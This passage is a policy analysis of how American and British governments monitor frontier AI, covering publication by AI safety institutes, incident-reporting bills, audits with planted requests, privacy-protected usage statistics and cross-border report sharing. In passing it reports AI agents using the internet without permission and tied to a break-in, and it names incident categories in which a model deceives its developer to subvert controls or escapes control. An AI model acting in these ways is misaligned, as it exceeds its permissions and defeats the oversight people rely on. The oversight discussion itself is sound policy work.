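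The list shows no separate assessment of an American model after June. The instruction may have applied only to American models, or officials may have relaxed it for Chinese ones. But separate assessments of American models were already rare, so the website can't show how many reports the instruction held back. The latest one on the list appears to be a joint test with Britain from before June 2025, when the institute still had its original name. The GLM-5.2 assessment still included some results for American models, as a comparison.

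The reports on Chinese models have also stopped including findings on propaganda and censorship, according to press reports that Khanna cites. But the AI Action Plan asked CAISI to research both and publish its findings as appropriate.

Members of both parties have objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let CAISI publish again. He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn companies about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Publication also matters for monitoring. Without it, if Cal OES received a report about a model that CAISI had already tested, it would not know what CAISI had found unless the two shared information privately.

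### Would closeness to the White House help?

Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could politicise decisions on matters such as biological weapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others thought being closer to President Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move.

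CAISI lacked influence where it was. In June the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISI seems to have tested the model concerned only days earlier. But Transformer found that these tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. An institute inside the White House might at least have its findings considered.

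The critics have the better argument on publication. Cairncross, one of the two officials who would supervise the CAISSI staff, was among those who told CAISI to stop publishing, according to Gizmodo. The president could therefore get better advice after the move, while the states, hospitals and foreign institutes get less information.

Britain is making a similar move. Ruth Anderson, a government minister, said that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI has continued to publish critical findings on American models, most recently on 1 December. This suggests that an institute can be close to a head of government and still publish criticism, although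 the British move may not be complete. AISI's website still placed it in the science department on 30 November, when its directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

AISI depends more obviously on the companies, which can withdraw its access. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. So far this dependence has not stopped AISI from publishing unwelcome results, such as those on GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks.

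## Which changes would show governments more, and what speaks against them?

Five reforms might show governments more. A law could guarantee AISI and CAISI the access that developers can now withdraw. The United States could create a federal duty to report incidents. Governments could gain a right to aggregate data on how people use AI, independent evaluators could have continuing access inside the companies, and countries could share incident reports with each other. A reporting duty that covers near misses would probably produce the most new evidence for the least public money, provided companies don't respond by looking for fewer failures.

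### A statutory footing for the institutes

A law that only made CAISSI permanent would make the institute harder to close but would bring in no new information. To find out about misuse, CAISSI would also need the power to demand records, which the European Commission has. It could then ask every large developer for its confirmed cases of attempted bank hacking over the past three months, instead of waiting for a developer to volunteer them.

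In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill with a subtitle on definitions and CAISI, as the institute was then called (*The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office).

The power would be of little use without more money and staff. It might also make companies less candid, because CAISI could use their disclosures against them. A government can avoid much of this problem by giving the power to a regulator and leaving the institute to run tests and analyse the records the regulator obtains. The law would then have to specify which test results the institute may keep from the regulator.

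An administration could also use such a power against companies it dislikes. It might demand one developer's records and ignore another's, or publish only the test results that suit it. Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats have already complained about the present system. In August 2026, they wrote to the Trump administration about its "unpredictable oversight" of frontier models and its opaque standards for judging them (Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

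Congress could reduce this risk by requiring CAISI to apply the same tests to every model above a threshold and to publish the results after a fixed delay. A fixed term for the director might help less, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president.

### Senator Warner's bill and a federal duty to report

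On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee, objected. Two days later, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner would not give up on the bill.

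The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set binding technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

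At present, CAISI learns of an incident only if a company or a state chooses to tell it. Under Warner's bill, incident reports would go to CAISI's parent department. But the ordinary deadline would be 30 days, compared with 15 in California and three in New York. If the 30 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, the report would have been due on 19 August, four weeks after the company told the public.

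The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. A bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, is more ambitious here. Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another Republican, proposed it on 23 July with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm:

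- unauthorised access to a model's weights;
- a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test for such behaviour;
- loss of control of a model.

A developer would therefore have to report the theft of a frontier model by a foreign spy even if nobody was hurt. California's SB 53 does not require this. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a loss of control. A near miss in which the model followed its instructions, such as a dangerous answer that a user ignored, might still go unreported.

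The FRONTIER Act would send reports to an under secretary and let state attorneys general opt in to receive them, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office. This would give some protection against political misuse, because a federal official could not suppress a report that several states also held. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day. A company that hid one incident for 60 days could owe $60 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

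Members of Congress put forward at least three other proposals in the summer of 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, which preceded the FRONTIER Act. Another House bill would require AI firms to report serious safety incidents (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026). Warner's July bill would make incident reporting voluntary (Curi, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, 2026).

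| Proposal | Date in 2026 | Incident reporting | Other main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 2 June | Mandatory | Would restrict state laws for three years |
| House Republican bill | June | Mandatory, including cybersecurity breaches | — |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | 21 July | Voluntary | Mandatory government testing before release |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Mandatory; three of four triggers need no harm | Licensed independent auditors |
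| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | 29 September | Mandatory, within 30 days or 72 hours | AI Safety Board |

In mid-September, senators from both parties were also discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Those talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

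Cruz argued that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Companies could still be required to report to the board, while a judge decided whether the board could demand a customer's conversations or impose a fine.

He also wants federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. A company that operates nationally can fairly complain about filing similar reports in three states under different deadlines. But if a federal law with a 30-day limit replaced New York's 72-hour limit, governments would learn of most incidents later than they will from January 2027. A federal law could instead let one report satisfy every state, if it met the shortest deadline and each state received a copy.

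Small firms have another reason to worry, because a start-up may have nobody whose job is to search logs or write to regulators. The FRONTIER Act's requirements vary with the developer's size, which makes sense for audits because they are expensive, but makes less sense for the first notice of an incident. A company with 20 staff can also lose control of a powerful model, and it can describe what happened on one page. Governments could require this one-page notice from every frontier developer, and longer reports and audits only from the large ones.

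### Companies that look less

A company can avoid reporting incidents by not finding them. If it cuts its monitoring team in half, it saves money, files fewer reports and looks safer. Higher fines for late reports would strengthen the incentive to monitor less, since they would not apply to incidents the company never noticed.

Aviation offers a partial answer. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not if it involved a crime or an accident. An AI law could similarly waive fines for near misses that developers report promptly and punish developers that conceal them.

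Protection removes a reason for developers to hide failures, but it does not fund the search for them. A law could therefore also set a minimum level of monitoring and let an institute check it with planted requests. Suppose AISI sends 200 realistic requests for help with fraud through ordinary accounts, and the developer's staff catch 150 of them. The detection rate is about 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points. If the developer confirms 900 real cases in the same month, the true number is probably about 1,200 (900 / 0.75), with a range of about 1,110 to 1,300.

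The estimate would be wrong if real fraudsters are better at avoiding detection than AISI's testers. Even so, a company would benefit from looking harder for fraud, because its detection rate would rise along with its confirmed cases. The law would have to bar developers from reporting the planted requests as crimes and require AISI to reveal them afterwards.

### A right to totals on how people use AI

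Stein and colleagues propose that governments collect aggregate data on who uses AI models and for what. An institute could then weight its test results by actual use to estimate how often a model fails in practice.

Sorting a random sample of a million conversations by purpose would cost about $490 at the price Tamkin and colleagues gave for Clio in 2024. A purpose behind 0.1 per cent of use would appear about 1,000 times, give or take 62 or so. One behind a millionth of use would appear about once, so the totals would show broad patterns but rarely a particular crime.

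Opponents of surveillance have good reason to be wary, because even totals can expose a person. Suppose a developer tells a government each day how many users in a small town have asked about HIV treatment. If the total rises from 41 on Monday to 42 on Tuesday, and an official knows that only one resident opened an account in between, the official can guess what that resident asked.

Differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting the privacy of people counted in statistics, deals with this by adding random noise to each total. The developer first counts accounts instead of conversations, so one account changes the total by at most one. It then adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 14. Noise of that size hides the difference between 41 and 42 but barely affects a total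 of 40,000.

One account can then change the probability of any reported result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. Ten such reports about the same people weaken the protection by raising that limit to e^1, or about 2.7, so a law would have to restrict how many questions an institute could ask. If one person can open several accounts, the developer also has to group that person's accounts or add more noise.

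The developer would count on its own servers, where the conversations would stay. A government's right to these totals should come with a ban on identifying individuals and a rule that officials need a warrant to read anyone's chats. Otherwise, a later government could use the same reporting system to look for political opponents. A legislature could still change these rules, and no mathematical method can prevent that.

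Companies also fear that competitors will use the figures to decide which markets to enter. An institute could accept ranges instead of exact sales-related numbers and delay publication for a year. It would also need data on business customers, which the 2026 studies with Clio did not cover. For customers with zero-retention contracts, the host would have to count requests as they arrived, before deleting them.

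### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator with continuing access could find out what a company's staff saw, when they saw it and why they decided not to report it. Evaluators can't learn this from a customer account or from tests before release. When OpenAI's staff noticed agents using the internet without permission in May 2026, an outsider reading the same logs might have asked whether the hacking tests should continue.

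The FRONTIER Act would make such access permanent at the largest companies. The under secretary would license independent verification organisations, and each very large frontier developer would have to retain one to continually assess its risk monitoring and safeguards. Illinois, by contrast, will require only one audit a year.

Each developer would still choose its own evaluator, and a strict evaluator may lose the contract. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill orders the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent. By the time a yearly report appears, a company may already have replaced a strict evaluator with a lenient one. Regulators could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers.

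The cost depends on how close the monitoring is. Round-the-clock monitoring at the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 30 employees, five per company. Assuming each costs $300,000 a year, the total would be $9 million a year, which is nearly CAISSI's annual budget but a small expense for those companies.

The evaluators would see customers' private messages, trade secrets and ways to defeat safeguards, so foreign spies would have a reason to recruit them. The logs should therefore stay on the company's machines, with a record of everything an evaluator opens. Evaluators could take their findings off site, but instructions for exploiting a weakness would stay confidential until the company had fixed it. These precautions would reduce the risk of a leak but couldn't stop a dishonest evaluator from memorising a way to defeat safeguards.

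After a serious failure, a separate investigator would be more useful than the company's usual evaluator, who may have missed the warning signs. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes but neither writes the safety rules nor issues fines, and lawyers cannot use its conclusions as evidence in suits for damages. Warner's AI Safety Board, by contrast, would set standards for developers, so it might be slow to conclude that one of them had caused an accident. An investigator outside the Commerce Department would not have that conflict of interest. Victims should still be able to obtain the underlying records, since a company could otherwise use the investigation to keep evidence out of court.

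### Sharing reports across borders

The Future Society proposes that governments share incident reports internationally. AISI could then, for example, learn from a report filed in Brussels that a model had begun deleting files, and test the version that British hospitals use. South Korea's institute has asked for something similar.

A common form would also save companies work. In 2027 a developer may have to describe the same event to the European Commission, three American states and perhaps the South Korean ministry. Governments could keep their own definitions and deadlines but agree on a few shared fields, such as the model's version, the date, the kind of failure and whether it is still happening.

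Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of six offices had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking a report within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98^6, or about 11 per cent. Governments could reduce the damage from a leak by circulating only the shared fields and keeping the technical details with the country that received the report. Personal data would stay there too, unless another country had a legal basis for requesting it.

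Governments may object even to that much. A report on an American model might embarrass an American company or reveal a weakness that foreign intelligence services could exploit. The channel that the United States and China agreed to in September covers only serious incidents, and a wider system would need a rule for what to share. Governments could use the criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested, though many reports would then not be shared abroad.

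### Britain's plan to start with principles

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles on AI should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. On 30 November, Burnham instead proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue through its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

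There is a case for seeking a G20 agreement before passing a British law. The leading developers are American, so a British law could have only a limited effect on its own. The G20 also includes China, which the network of AI institutes does not. If G20 members agreed on what companies should disclose, Britain could write a law that matched other countries' rules, and companies would have less reason to complain about another reporting system.

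But G20 declarations are not binding, and the group works by consensus. Members that disagree about how much to disclose may agree on wording that each can interpret as it likes. Summits usually take place late in the year, so a bill that waited for the compact could hardly become law before 2028. Until then, AISI would still rely on the companies' goodwill.

In the meantime, Parliament could pass a much smaller law requiring any developer that sells a frontier model in Britain to send AISI a copy of each incident report it files with the European Commission or an American state. New York's RAISE Act already uses this method for reports to federal agencies. This would cost companies almost nothing, and Britain would not need its own definition of an incident. AISI would still hear nothing about events that the European and American laws don't cover, including most near misses.
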